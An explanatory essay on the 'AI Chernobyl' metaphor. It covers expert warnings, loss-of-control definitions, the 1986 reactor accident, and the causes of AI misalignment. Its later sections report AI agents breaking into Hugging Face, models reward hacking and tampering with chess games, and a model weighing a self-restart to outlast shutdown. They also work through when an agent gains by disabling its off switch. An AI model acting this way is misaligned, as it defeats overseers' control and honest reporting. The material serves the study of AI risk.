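# Could AI Have Its Chernobyl? Self-Replication, Failed Safeguards and the Loss of Control

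## What do people mean by an AI Chernobyl?

An "AI Chernobyl" is a hypothetical disaster in which artificial intelligence does enough damage to disrupt a whole country or the world economy. The name comes from the Soviet nuclear power station where a reactor exploded in April 1986. Writers on AI policy were making the comparison by 2023, and scientists, company heads and journalists have since used it for different purposes.

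Its best-known user is Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that underlies modern machine learning, and who left Google in 2023 so that he could speak openly about the risks. "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl," he told the Guardian in an interview of 3 November 2026, from which Landymore (2026), in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*, quotes. Hinton was not predicting a nuclear accident. According to Khaama Press' *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of Major AI Crisis by 2027*, he was comparing the scale of the two events, and he had two examples in mind: an attack on the electricity supply carried out with AI, or a week in which the financial system stops working. (Landymore runs the examples together, so that the attack on the power supply brings down the banks as well. Most other accounts of the interview keep them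 apart.)

Hinton also said that "we could recover from" such a disaster, and that the shock would make people "sit up and take notice", by which he meant "world leaders other than Trump". NDTV, the Indian broadcaster, reports that he does not count himself a "doomer" and that his gut feeling is "we're still in control". His forecast is therefore milder than the name "AI Chernobyl" suggests. Its timing is one scientist's judgement, though people in the industry have given similar dates. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that many insiders expect a major event within six to twelve months, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, internet connections, or even power and water. These people read the same news and talk to one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters would be.

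Hinton paired Chernobyl with the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which happened seven years earlier, in 1979. He compared the Three Mile Island accident to an incident in the summer of 2026, when AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. (An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a command line or a browser, so it can carry out a task in many steps.) He regards such incidents as warning signs of what may follow, according to *«Ίσως τελικά η ανθρωπότητα να ήταν καλύτερα χωρίς την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη»*, an article on the Greek news site iefimerida.

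Treating Three Mile Island as a warning about Chernobyl assumes that the two accidents are of the same kind, so that the smaller is evidence of how likely the larger is. No human attacker directed the agents at Hugging Face against the site, but one might well direct an attack on a power grid. In that case, the summer's break-ins would still show how capable the tools had become, but they would be much weaker evidence about whether a disaster of Hinton's sort was on its way.

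### An accident, a shock to governments, or a collapse of trust

Some people who invoke Chernobyl mean an ordinary accident, in which a powerful technology fails because its makers did not understand it or skimped on precautions. *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is an early example. It argues that the Cold War arms race drew attention away from the less obvious dangers of a new and still experimental technology. The worst nuclear catastrophe of the era then happened at an obscure power plant, through a flawed design, operators' mistakes and a failure of simple safety measures. The lesson for AI is that governments preoccupied with a rival's weapons may overlook the risk of an accident in a civilian system.

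The version that now gets the most attention is an accident with a system that its makers cannot control. Journalists often call such a system "rogue". Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) defines rogue AI as versions that act outside human control or pursue goals that humans did not intend. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, described such an event in September 2026, in which AI agents, acting as a swarm, seize control of the internet and cause damage that may run to "hundreds of billions of dollars". Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* pairs this with the reaction of Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security firm Expel, who thought the idea "far-fetched". They disagree about whether the event could happen at all, and much of the evidence on self-copying and failed safeguards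 bears on that question.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has publicized a different use of the comparison, in which the disaster matters because of what governments would do afterwards. At a summit in New Delhi in early 2026, he said that the heads of the leading AI companies had admitted to enormous risks and that some privately wished they could stop. One of them, whom he did not name, had told him that the scenarios were so grim that "the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster", because governments would then regulate. NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* includes this quotation, which gives the executive's view, but also loosely paraphrases Russell as saying that only such a disaster could jolt world leaders into action. Russell himself asked governments to look at the risks now and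 set an acceptable level for each type of consequence.

The executive evidently called a disaster the "best case" because they had ruled out a better one, in which governments regulate in time and no disaster happens. Of the outcomes that remain, a disaster that people survive and learn from is plainly better than a race that continues without interruption until something happens from which there is no recovery. Policy researchers call such a survivable disaster a warning shot, meaning an accident harmful enough to change policy but small enough to recover from. The remark is second-hand and anonymous, so it is weak evidence of what company heads in general believe, but Hinton, speaking under his own name, used the same reasoning when he hoped that leaders would "take notice".

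Other speakers worry about the industry's reputation. Tangermann's *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event* cites an early 2026 report in the Economist that heads of AI companies feared a Chernobyl-style event would turn the public against their technology. Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, made the same point to the Guardian using the example of the Hindenburg, a German airship that burned while landing in New Jersey in 1937. He said the fire "destroyed global interest in airships" and considered a similar moment "a real risk for AI". He blamed commercial pressure on a promising technology that has not been tested enough.

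None of Wooldridge's examples involves a system running out of control. Landymore's *Oxford Researcher Warns That AI Is Heading for a Hindenburg-Style Disaster* lists a deadly software update for self-driving cars and a bad AI-driven decision that brings down a major company. Wooldridge regards today's chatbots as only tools, "glorified spreadsheets". If an AI Chernobyl means a spectacular failure that ruins public confidence, a person can expect one and still think the idea of a runaway system is absurd.

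Just Security's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment*, from 2025, supports this fear with figures on nuclear power. More than half of Americans supported expanding nuclear power in the early 1970s, but nearly two-thirds opposed it by 1984. The article cites a statistical analysis that associates Three Mile Island with a 72 percent decline in reactor construction worldwide, and says that after Chernobyl countries were more than 90 percent less likely to build nuclear plants than before. These associations do not show how much of the decline the accidents caused. American opinion had also turned two years before Chernobyl, which suggests that the public can turn against a technology without a disaster on that scale. If the Hugging Face break-in really was AI's Three Mile Island, some of the damage to the industry's reputation should already be visible.

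Russell's executive and the Just Security article both predict that a frightened public would demand that governments step in. The executive would welcome this as the way out of a race that no company can leave on its own. The Just Security article argues for preventing it, because rules written in a panic could cripple a useful technology and give China an advantage. The AI companies appear to hold both attitudes. Curi reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms are privately rehearsing for a public and political revolt after a catastrophe. They see no chance of regulation passing now, but they want to shape the laws that American leaders would turn to after one. OpenAI told her that it runs exercises on a range of scenarios and does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

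### A system acting alone, or people using one

Hinton spoke of an AI-powered attack, which leaves open who the attacker is, and accounts of his interview differ on this. The Hungarian site 444's headline, *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026), refers to the first worldwide act of "AI sabotage", which suggests that the AI is the saboteur. The Romanian agency Mediafax, in *Un laureat Nobel avertizează că inteligența artificială ar putea provoca un „Cernobîl digital"*, takes him to mean that somebody would use AI to attack power grids or financial systems. Landymore allows for both, with AIs acting "on their own or under the direction of nefarious actors".

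These are different dangers. In 2026 a hacker from China allegedly used AI tools built on Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, to steal data from tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers, and asked Anthropic's Claude Code to help find places to sell it. Curi cites the case, which he takes from the security firm CrowdStrike, as an example of the damage one person can do. A person chose the target and wanted the money, whatever the tools contributed. Police can look for him, and companies can try to refuse him service. In the Hugging Face case, nobody at OpenAI had meant the agents to attack the site, so there was no criminal to deter, and the remedy has to lie in how developers train, confine and monitor their systems.

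Some cases combine deliberate misuse with loss of control. A criminal might direct an agent to attack one bank, then find that it has moved on to others and that he can't stop it.

Whether a person directed the AI matters little if "Chernobyl" means a shock to governments or a collapse of trust. A family without electricity for a week will not much care who or what gave the order, and Curi notes that people will argue over who is to blame either way. The distinction is crucial to the claim that AI systems could escape their makers, because even a long record of thefts by human hackers does little to support that claim. Tangermann illustrates the fears of AI executives with military targeting, biological weapons, ransomware and phishing, all of which involve people using AI.

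### Weights, safeguards and copies

The argument that an AI system could escape its developers' control relies on a few technical ideas. The most basic is a model's weights, the numbers set during training that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. DeepSeek, for example, publishes its models' weights and cannot take them back once someone has downloaded them. Other developers keep their weights on their own servers, where they can monitor how customers use the model and cut off those who misuse it.

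A safeguard is any measure meant to keep a system within limits. Examples include training a chatbot to refuse requests for malware, a filter that blocks dangerous answers, and a second program that monitors an agent's actions and alerts a human. A sandbox is a safeguard for testing, a closed computing environment that the system should not be able to reach beyond. An off switch, or "kill switch", is the last resort. Two members of the US House of Representatives, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, have introduced a bill to require one for advanced AI, and Curi notes that experts have questioned whether turning off all AI systems is feasible. Part of the difficulty is that a company can shut down machines it runs or rents, but not a copy of the weights running somewhere else. It is also unclear, as Axios observes, whether humans could stop a system designed to evade them.

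Self-replication means that an AI agent sets up a working copy of itself, including its weights and supporting software, on another machine without any person deciding that it should. For example, an agent with access to its own weights and a second server might transfer everything the model needs and start it there. This counts as self-replication if the new copy begins to answer, but not if the files arrive and nothing runs. A company starting a thousand instances of a model in its own data centre does not count either, because the company made the copies and can turn them off.

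These experiments can measure capability or propensity, which press reports often confuse. Capability is what a system can do when instructed to try, while propensity is how readily it does something without being told to. If testers order an agent to get out of a sandbox and it does, they have learned that it has the capability. If they give another agent a programming puzzle and it leaves the sandbox to look for the answer, they have also learned something about its propensity. A human attacker needs only the capability, since he supplies the intention. A system needs both to escape its developers unprompted, so a demonstration in which researchers told the model to copy itself tests only its capability.

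Neither property is easy to measure. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, says the part each plays in a loss of control is still poorly understood. It advises policymakers to work instead on three factors outside the system. The first is the deployment context, meaning the system's job and setting. A power grid, an army or an AI laboratory calls for more caution than a shop's help desk. The second is affordances, the resources and openings through which the system can affect the world, and the third is permissions, its authority to use them. An assistant with access to a company's bank account has an affordance. If it may prepare payments but a person must release them, its permission is narrow, and an error or a hidden aim can do only limited harm. The approach is appealing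 because an operator can restrict permissions today without first knowing what the model is inclined to do.

### Degrees of lost control

Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside its developers' or operators' intentions and they cannot promptly correct or stop it. Published definitions differ on which events count. The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities in AI safety, reserves the term for systems outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". A bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal covers far more, including a system that behaves contrary to its operators' instructions or works beyond the scope they intended. An agent that escaped its sandbox and was shut down within two days would qualify under the bill but not under the Singapore Consensus. Stix and colleagues, who collected these definitions, also looked at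 how other industries use the term, but found little that helped. In aviation it can refer to an aircraft departing from its flight path, and in the car industry to a vehicle swerving off the driver's intended course.

They propose speaking of degrees. They took twelve concrete scenarios from the literature and placed each on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence is how hard the harm is to interrupt once it is under way. They used the results to define three bands.

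| Degree | Harm | Can people contain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, below the economic threshold that US agencies use for a national-level event | Yes, relatively easily |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering | Yes, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent, such as human extinction | No |

Stix and colleagues warn that the boundaries are not exact. They used economic impact as a proxy for both severity and persistence, but it is a rough measure, particularly of persistence, because a very expensive event may be over in a day. They also don't estimate how likely any scenario is. The scale works well as a guard against what they call "crying wolf", where people use the gravest term for every malfunction until nobody believes it in grave cases either. People can overuse the word "Chernobyl"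 in the same way.

On this scale, the break-ins of summer 2026 look like Deviations. Curi, writing in October, still treated the first significant real-world harm from unsafe AI as a future event. A week without banking or electricity would be a Bounded loss of control if an AI system caused it and the operators could not quickly stop that system. If a criminal caused it using AI tools that did exactly as he asked, it would not be a loss of control at all, even though the harm would be just as great.

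Either event would be far less severe than what some people in the industry fear most. In September 2026 Samuel Marks, who leads work at Anthropic on how humans can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, wrote that AI developers believe their technology "could cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", possibly within a few years. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) quotes him and several colleagues. That outcome would be a Strict loss of control, whereas an AI Chernobyl, as Hinton and Russell's executive use the term, would leave survivors who could learn from it and write new rules.

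## What went wrong at Chernobyl?

The Chernobyl nuclear power station, about 100 km north of Kiev in what was then Soviet Ukraine, had four working reactors. Unit 4 exploded at about 1:24 in the morning on 26 April 1986, during a test of a safety system. The standard accounts of the causes are two reports by INSAG, a group of experts who advise the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The group wrote the first, the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), or INSAG-1, in the week after Soviet scientists presented their explanation in Vienna. In the second, the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), or INSAG-7, the group changed its mind on several important points. INSAG-7 also reprints a 1991 inquiry by a Soviet state commission under N. A. Shteynberg, which contains a detailed timeline of the night. Understanding where the two reports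 disagree requires a little physics.

### How a reactor stays under control

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases heat and two or three new neutrons, some of which split other nuclei. Engineers describe this chain reaction by its multiplication factor, k, which is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. The power is steady if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and grows if k is above 1. After N generations, it is the starting power multiplied by kᴺ. Operators lower k by pushing in control rods, which contain a material that absorbs neutrons, and raise it by pulling them out. Engineers say that anything that raises k adds "reactivity".

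A generation of neutrons can last a thousandth of a second or less, so a reactor with k even slightly above 1 would be impossible to control if every neutron came out at once. Of the neutrons that uranium-235 produces, 99.35 percent are prompt, meaning that they appear the moment the nucleus splits, but the fragments of the nucleus emit the other 0.65 percent about 13 seconds later on average. *Changes In Reactor Power With Time* (2004), a chapter from a training course on Canadian reactors, gives the average generation time for all neutrons as 0.9935 × 0.001 + 0.0065 × 13, or about 0.085 seconds, which is 85 times longer than for prompt neutrons alone.

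Suppose that k rises to 1.0005 in a reactor running at 60 percent of full power. The chapter rounds the average generation to 0.1 seconds, so 1,000 generations take 100 seconds. They multiply the power by 1.0005 to the power 1,000, which is 1.65, and bring the reactor to 99 percent. The operators have more than a minute and a half to notice and respond. If all the neutrons were prompt, the same 1,000 generations would take one second. The gap widens quickly if nobody intervenes:

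| Time after k rises to 1.0005 | Growth in power with delayed neutrons | Growth in power with prompt neutrons only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1.005 times | 1.65 times |
| 10 seconds | 1.05 times | about 150 times |
| 100 seconds | 1.65 times | about 5 × 10²¹ times |

The last figure is physically meaningless, since the reactor would have destroyed itself long before.

Delayed neutrons slow the growth of a reactor's power only while the chain reaction depends on them. When k is 1, every 100 neutrons lead to only 99.35 prompt neutrons in the next generation, so the reaction would fade without the delayed ones. Once k passes about 1.0065, the prompt neutrons alone exceed 100 and the reaction can grow without the delayed ones, a state engineers call prompt critical. In an example from IAEA training material, with k at 1.012 and a neutron lifetime of 60 millionths of a second, power grows more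 than sevenfold in a hundredth of a second. Even a fast emergency shutdown needs about a second to take effect, so the only real protection is to keep the reactor from ever becoming prompt critical.

### Steam, graphite and the shutdown rods

Unit 4 was an RBMK, a Soviet design. Its core was a stack of graphite 7 metres high and nearly 12 metres across, and vertical tubes running through it held the uranium fuel. Water flowed up the tubes and boiled, and the steam drove two turbines. The graphite slowed the neutrons, which made them more likely to split uranium. The water carried off the heat, but it also absorbed some neutrons. When water turned to steam, there was less of it to absorb them, so k went up, and the extra power boiled more water. Engineers call steam bubbles "voids" and this tendency a positive void coefficient. In most Western reactors, the water itself slows the neutrons,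 so boiling weakens the reaction.

At normal power this didn't matter much, because opposing effects, such as the heating of the fuel, outweighed it. Below about a fifth of full power, it outweighed them, and a rise in power tended to cause a further rise.

The strength of the effect also depended on what was in the core. A new RBMK contained extra neutron absorbers, so losing all its cooling water would have weakened the reaction. As the fuel aged, operators took the absorbers out to get more energy from it. After that, losing all the water could add four to five times the reactivity needed to make the reactor prompt critical. The designers had calculated that the reactor would shut itself down in such an accident.

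The control rods also had a flaw. Most had a length of graphite below the absorbing part, which kept water out of the channel when the operators raised the rod. The graphite was shorter than the core, so when the rod was fully raised, there were 1.25 metres of water both above and below the graphite. As the rod moved down, the graphite pushed out the water beneath it. Because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, the rods could speed up the reaction in the bottom of the core for the first few seconds of an emergency shutdown.

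How much this mattered depended on how many rods were already partly inserted, since those would start to absorb neutrons at once. Shteynberg's commission cited later calculations for three cases. With the equivalent of 30 rods in the core, the shutdown system removed a lot of reactivity. With 15, it was weak for the first six seconds. With 7, it *added* reactivity for the first eight of the 18 seconds that full insertion took.

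### The night of the test

A nuclear power station needs electricity to run its cooling pumps. If it loses its outside supply, diesel generators take over, but they take time to start. The engineers at Chernobyl wanted to find out whether a turbine, still spinning after its steam had been cut off, could power the pumps for the 40 to 50 seconds in between. Attempts since 1982 had failed because the voltage dropped too quickly. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, the plan was to try again just before Unit 4 closed for maintenance, with the reactor at about 30 percent of full power. The staff considered it an electrical test that didn't affect nuclear safety, and left electrical specialists in charge.

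The operators began to reduce power soon after 01:00 on 25 April. By early afternoon the reactor was at half power, and at 14:00 they disconnected the emergency cooling system, as the test plan required. Then the controller of the Kiev grid asked them to postpone the test. They ran the reactor at half power for another nine hours, with the emergency cooling still disconnected, and resumed the reduction at 23:10.

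At 00:28, while the operators were switching between automatic control systems, the power plunged to 30 megawatts of heat, about 1 percent of the maximum. The test called for 700 to 1,000 megawatts. Raising the power again was hard because of xenon-135, a gas that strongly absorbs neutrons. Splitting uranium produces iodine, which decays into xenon. At high power, neutrons destroy the xenon about as fast as it forms. After the power drops, they destroy less of it while the iodine keeps decaying, so the xenon builds up for hours and lowers k.

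To compensate, the operators pulled out more and more control rods. By about one o'clock they had brought the reactor to 200 megawatts and could get it no higher, so they decided to run the test at that power. The rules required the equivalent of at least 15 rods to stay in the core, but a calculation after the accident put the number at 8.

By now, xenon was most concentrated in the middle of the reactor core, and the top and bottom halves were behaving almost like two separate reactors. The operators had all eight main pumps running instead of the usual six, and the water entering the core was only about 3°C below boiling, so a small rise in power would produce a lot of steam. They had also blocked the automatic shutdown that would have followed when the second turbine stopped. According to INSAG-1, they did this so they could repeat the test if it failed.

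At 01:23:04 the operators closed the steam valves and the test began. Four of the eight pumps slowed down with the turbine. Over the next 35 seconds the flow of water fell by 10 to 15 percent and a little more steam formed. Shteynberg's commission found nothing in the instrument records for this period that required the staff to intervene.

At 01:23:40 the engineer at the controls pressed the emergency shutdown button, for reasons the commission could not establish. The emergency rods and the manually operated control rods began to move down, nearly all of them from the top of the core, and power surged in the lower part. At 01:23:43 alarms went off for high and fast-rising power. Fuel broke up and burst the tubes around it, and water flashed to steam throughout the core, which raised the power further because of the void coefficient. The rods jammed about halfway down.

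The Soviet scientists calculated that the power reached 100 times its normal maximum within four seconds of the button being pressed. They relied on a computer model because the instruments were too slow to track the surge. Steam pressure lifted the reactor's cover, a plate weighing at least 1,000 tonnes, and tore apart the remaining tubes. Two or three seconds later, a second explosion hurled graphite and fuel out of the building. Its cause is uncertain, but it may have been hydrogen burning in air or another surge of power.

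### Two official accounts

Valeriy Legasov, who led the Soviet delegation in Vienna, blamed the operators. According to Nuclear Engineering International's summary, he said that the RBMK had weaknesses but that only flagrant violations of the safety rules could have led to the disaster. The Soviet paper for the meeting, which the IAEA circulated, quoted Mikhail Gorbachev on the need for "discipline, order and organization". Western specialists largely accepted the Soviet explanation. An American review of the Soviet evidence, *Accident at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant and its consequences*, describes "an almost incredible series of errors". INSAG found the explanation plausible and did not try to work out alternatives. Its first report discussed the void coefficient but called the operators' errors and violations the major factors.

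The delegation had not told the meeting about the flaw in the rods. It came to light partly because foreign analysts, working from the Soviet data, had trouble getting their models to produce a large enough surge from steam alone and went looking for something else that could have contributed. Soviet experts first acknowledged the effect in 1987. By 1992 INSAG also had the findings of two Soviet inquiries, and it revised its judgement of most of the operators' supposed offences:

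| What happened | INSAG-1 (1986) | INSAG-7 (1992) |
|---|---|---|
| Power fell to 30 megawatts | Operator error | Cause unknown; perhaps a fault in the control system |
| Staff ran the reactor below 700 megawatts | Forbidden | No rule forbade it, though one should have |
| Staff blocked the shutdown linked to the turbines | A serious violation; this shutdown would have saved the reactor | Normal procedure at low power; this shutdown might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
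| Too few rods remained in the core | The operator had a printout that showed this and carried on | A violation, but the operator probably didn't know the figure |
| An operator pressed the shutdown button | Too late to help | Probably made the surge much worse |

The row about the rods matters most, because everyone agrees that the staff broke this rule. They had no convenient display of the figure. The computer that calculated it was some 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to process its measurements. The staff also misunderstood the rule, thinking it was meant to help them spread the power evenly through the core. Nobody had told them that breaking it could make the emergency shutdown dangerous.

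INSAG still considered the operators' critical actions "most ill judged", and it especially criticised their decision to change the test on the spot when they could not reach the planned power. It added that, with nearly all the rods at the top of the core, emergency protection would have been poor even without the flaw in the rods. But the operators do not seem to have been unusually reckless. Psychologists who studied the Chernobyl staff found them typical of Soviet nuclear workers, "no better, but no worse" than those at other plants. If an ordinary crew could destroy the reactor, replacing the crew would not have made the other RBMKs safe.

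INSAG traced both the design and the conduct of the test to a weak "safety culture", a term it had coined in its first report. It means, roughly, that everyone from the ministry to the control room puts safety first. Perhaps the clearest sign of this weakness is that nobody reconnected the emergency cooling system during a nine-hour delay, although disconnecting it was permitted and had no effect on the accident.

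Some of the physics is still in dispute. INSAG accepted that it is "not known for certain" what started the surge. The Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, the scientific manager of the RBMK project, compared 13 possible causes, including sabotage and a hydrogen explosion, with the recorded data, and only the rod effect fitted. The institute that had designed the reactor continued to argue that some disturbance in the cooling water must have come first. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, disputed even the second report's account of the cooling water. In *Why INSAG has still got it wrong*, an article for Nuclear Engineering International, Dyatlov (1995) denied that the high flow from the extra pumps had made the water boil at the bottom of the core. He had a motive to blame the design, because a Soviet court had sentenced him to ten years in prison, but that doesn't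 show he was wrong about the water. INSAG thought the exact trigger hardly mattered, since several features of the reactor could each have caused a similar accident.

### The warnings of 1975 and 1983

The designers had known about the main defects for years. On 30 November 1975 a fuel channel broke in the first RBMK, at the Leningrad power station, and released radioactivity. As at Chernobyl, the operators had been running the reactor with far fewer rods in the core than the rules required. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in the channel, but the commission that the responsible ministry set up afterwards was concerned with the reactor's design. In 1976 the Kurchatov Institute called for an additional, faster shutdown system to counter the effect of steam, but nobody built one until after the Chernobyl accident.

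Engineers found the flaw in the rods in late 1983, while starting up a new RBMK at Ignalina in Lithuania. According to Shteynberg's commission, tests during the start-up of Chernobyl's Unit 4 revealed the same flaw in the same weeks. The Kurchatov Institute warned that the effect was extremely dangerous and that further study would probably uncover other dangerous situations. The chief design engineer wrote to the other plants, promised changes to the rods and proposed that operators never fully withdraw more than 150 of the 211. But "apparently the matter was forgotten," INSAG wrote. The engineer did not make the changes, and the limit never entered the plants' instructions.

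Little came of this, partly because of secrecy, or at least silence. The people who ran the other RBMKs never learned the real causes of the Leningrad accident, and the staff at Chernobyl could hardly draw lessons from it when they knew of it only as a pipe defect. Specialists also widely believed that the dangerous combination of conditions would never arise. The regulator was in no position to insist on changes, because until 1984 the state committee that supervised nuclear safety was a division of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design. The rules required the designers to submit a list of the ways in which Unit 4 broke the safety regulations. They never did, so officially there were no violations and nobody had to compensate for them.

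Money and the need for electricity also played a part. The designers had avoided a system that would drop all the control rods at every alarm, because the plants supplied a large share of the grid's power and a sudden shutdown would disrupt the supply.

Less than a month and a half after the accident, the authorities announced the main technical remedies. They added more absorbers to the cores, raised the minimum number of rods from 15 to 30 and lowered the rods' upper position to 1.2 metres inside the core. Later they added a fast shutdown system that worked in 2.5 seconds. Several of these measures had been proposed years before the accident.

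### Deaths, illness and evacuation

By the time of the Vienna meeting, 31 plant workers and members of the emergency teams had died. INSAG-1 attributes 29 of these deaths to acute radiation sickness, often made worse by severe skin burns. It counts 203 people with symptoms of the sickness, all staff or firefighters who were at the site in the first hours. Firefighters put out the fires around the reactor by five in the morning, but the core kept releasing large amounts of radioactive material for about nine days, while crews dropped some 5,000 tonnes of sand, clay, lead and other materials on it. The authorities evacuated 135,000 people from within about 30 km of the plant. None of them showed symptoms of acute radiation sickness.

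Cancers are much harder to count, because doctors usually can't tell a case caused by radiation from one that would have occurred anyway. In preliminary estimates in 1986, INSAG expected the accident to increase cancers among the evacuees by no more than about 0.6 percent over 70 years. For most other regions of the European Soviet Union, it expected an increase of about 0.03 percent, and at most 0.15 percent. If we assume for illustration that one person in four would develop cancer anyway, that means up to about 200 extra cases among the evacuees and 75 to 375 per million people in those other regions. Across tens of millions of people, the total could reach thousands and still be too small to show up in national statistics.

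Later United Nations assessments confirmed radiation sickness in 134 people, down from the 203 first reported. In 2005 a group of UN agencies that included the World Health Organization projected that radiation might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the most heavily exposed people. Estimates for the whole of Europe are higher, but they depend on whether very small doses do any harm, because most of the people they cover received only a little radiation.

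## Why might an AI system act against its developers' intentions?

The RBMK's designers chose every part of it and still misjudged how it would behave. AI developers face a further difficulty because they train a model's behaviour into it rather than writing it out. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI agents, the model attempts a task many times and a program scores each attempt. The training process then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more common. The developers can see the scores, but they can't simply read the weights to find out what the model has learned to pursue. Researchers call it misalignment when a model pursues something other than what its developers intended.

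The score used to train a model may reward something the developers never wanted. Even if the score is sound, the model may learn a different goal that happens to earn the same points during training. Even a model with a harmless goal may do harm, because staying switched on and gaining resources would help with almost any goal.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. In one study, AI agents played chess against Stockfish, a very strong chess program, and some altered the record of the position in their own favour. OpenAI's o3 tried this in 74 percent of games and a DeepSeek model in 8 percent, according to *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critical review from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The agents were more likely to cheat if the researchers told them they could not win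 by normal play. Summerfield and colleagues accept the result for o3, but object that the study also counted unexpected moves as attempts to confuse the opponent, when the agent may just have played badly.

How often models cheat depends heavily on the task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports rates from zero, for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to 13.9 percent, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. But in *SpecBench* (2026), which covers longer programming jobs, Claude Opus 4.5 cheated in 84 percent of its attempts at one set of tasks, more than either of the other two models. A clean record on one test is therefore weak evidence that a model won't cheat on another. The gap between the agents' scores and the real quality of their work also widened as they took more steps, which is discouraging because developers are giving agents longer and longer jobs.

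Cheating at programming exercises is a minor problem in itself, but a model that learns to do it may also misbehave in other ways. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an experiment in which models that had learned to reward hack, or cheat on their training tasks, also did worse on tests of other kinds of misbehaviour, as earlier researchers had found. Closing the loopholes in the training tasks reduced the effect. So did "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this exercise, so that it doesn't learn to cheat as a form of disobedience. Training the model beforehand on invented documents meant to prevent the effect didn't work. The model still misbehaved afterwards, even though it seemed to have absorbed what the documents taught.

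### Goals that fit only the training

CoinRun is a video game in which the player runs from left to right, dodges enemies and collects a coin. In the standard version, the coin is always at the right end of the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained an agent on this version and then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and ran to the end of the level, but it often ignored the coin on the way.

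The scoring was correct, and the agent earned its reward only for getting the coin. But in every training level, getting to the end earned the same reward, and the agent learned to do that instead. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The failure is more worrying than ordinary incompetence because the agent was as skilful as before, and a capable system can make a lot of progress towards the wrong goal.

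More varied training helps. The more often the researchers placed the coin at random during training, the less often the agent missed it later. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a team at Google DeepMind repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position only within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to learn to find it anywhere.

That remedy depends on knowing what to vary, which is easy with a coin but harder when the feature that never changes is human supervision. Suppose developers check everything an agent does during training. "Follow the rules" and "follow the rules when somebody is checking" then earn the same scores, so the scores don't show which one the agent has learned. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes a similar point about punishment. If reviewers mark a model down whenever they catch it seeking power,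 they may teach it to seek power discreetly.

### Staying on and gaining resources

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that any efficient system with a goal would tend to acquire the same sub-goals, whatever its main goal was. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) lists four: becoming more efficient, keeping others from changing the main goal, gaining resources and avoiding being shut down. Nobody would need to program these in. The philosopher Nick Bostrom restated the idea in 2012, and it is now known as instrumental convergence. *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes him as writing that even agents that did not value survival for its own sake would "care instrumentally to some degree" about it. Bostrom also held that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal, so a very intelligent machine would not necessarily recognize that a goal was silly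 and drop it.

An agent rewarded only for finishing a task can have an incentive to prevent its own shutdown. Suppose it earns 1 point for finishing and nothing otherwise, and there is a 20 percent chance that someone will switch it off first. It can expect 0.8 points if it leaves the off switch alone, or 1 point minus the expected penalty if it disables the switch. Disabling the switch is therefore the better choice for the agent whenever the expected penalty is below 0.2 points. With a 1-point penalty and a 10 percent chance of getting caught, the expected penalty is only 0.1, which leaves the agent with 0.9 points. To deter it, the developers would have to raise the chance of catching it above 20 percent or the penalty above 2 points.

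The calculation is the same for any task, but the result depends on how long the task takes. If the agent faces the same 20 percent risk of shutdown every day for five days, it has only a 33 percent chance of finishing (0.8 multiplied by itself five times), and it does better by preventing shutdown as long as the expected penalty is below 0.67.

IT之家's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, describes a mild case from inside OpenAI. A model working as a researcher's assistant learned from a Slack conversation that a system update would shut down the instance it was running on. It considered setting up an outside job to restart it, then dropped the idea. Instead it saved handover notes, warned the researcher, asked for a missing access key and, once it had the key, moved itself to the new environment. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said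 that this did not amount to misalignment, but that a model which prepares for shutdown could make other incidents more serious. The case illustrates Omohundro's argument, since the assistant had work to do and could not do it while switched off.

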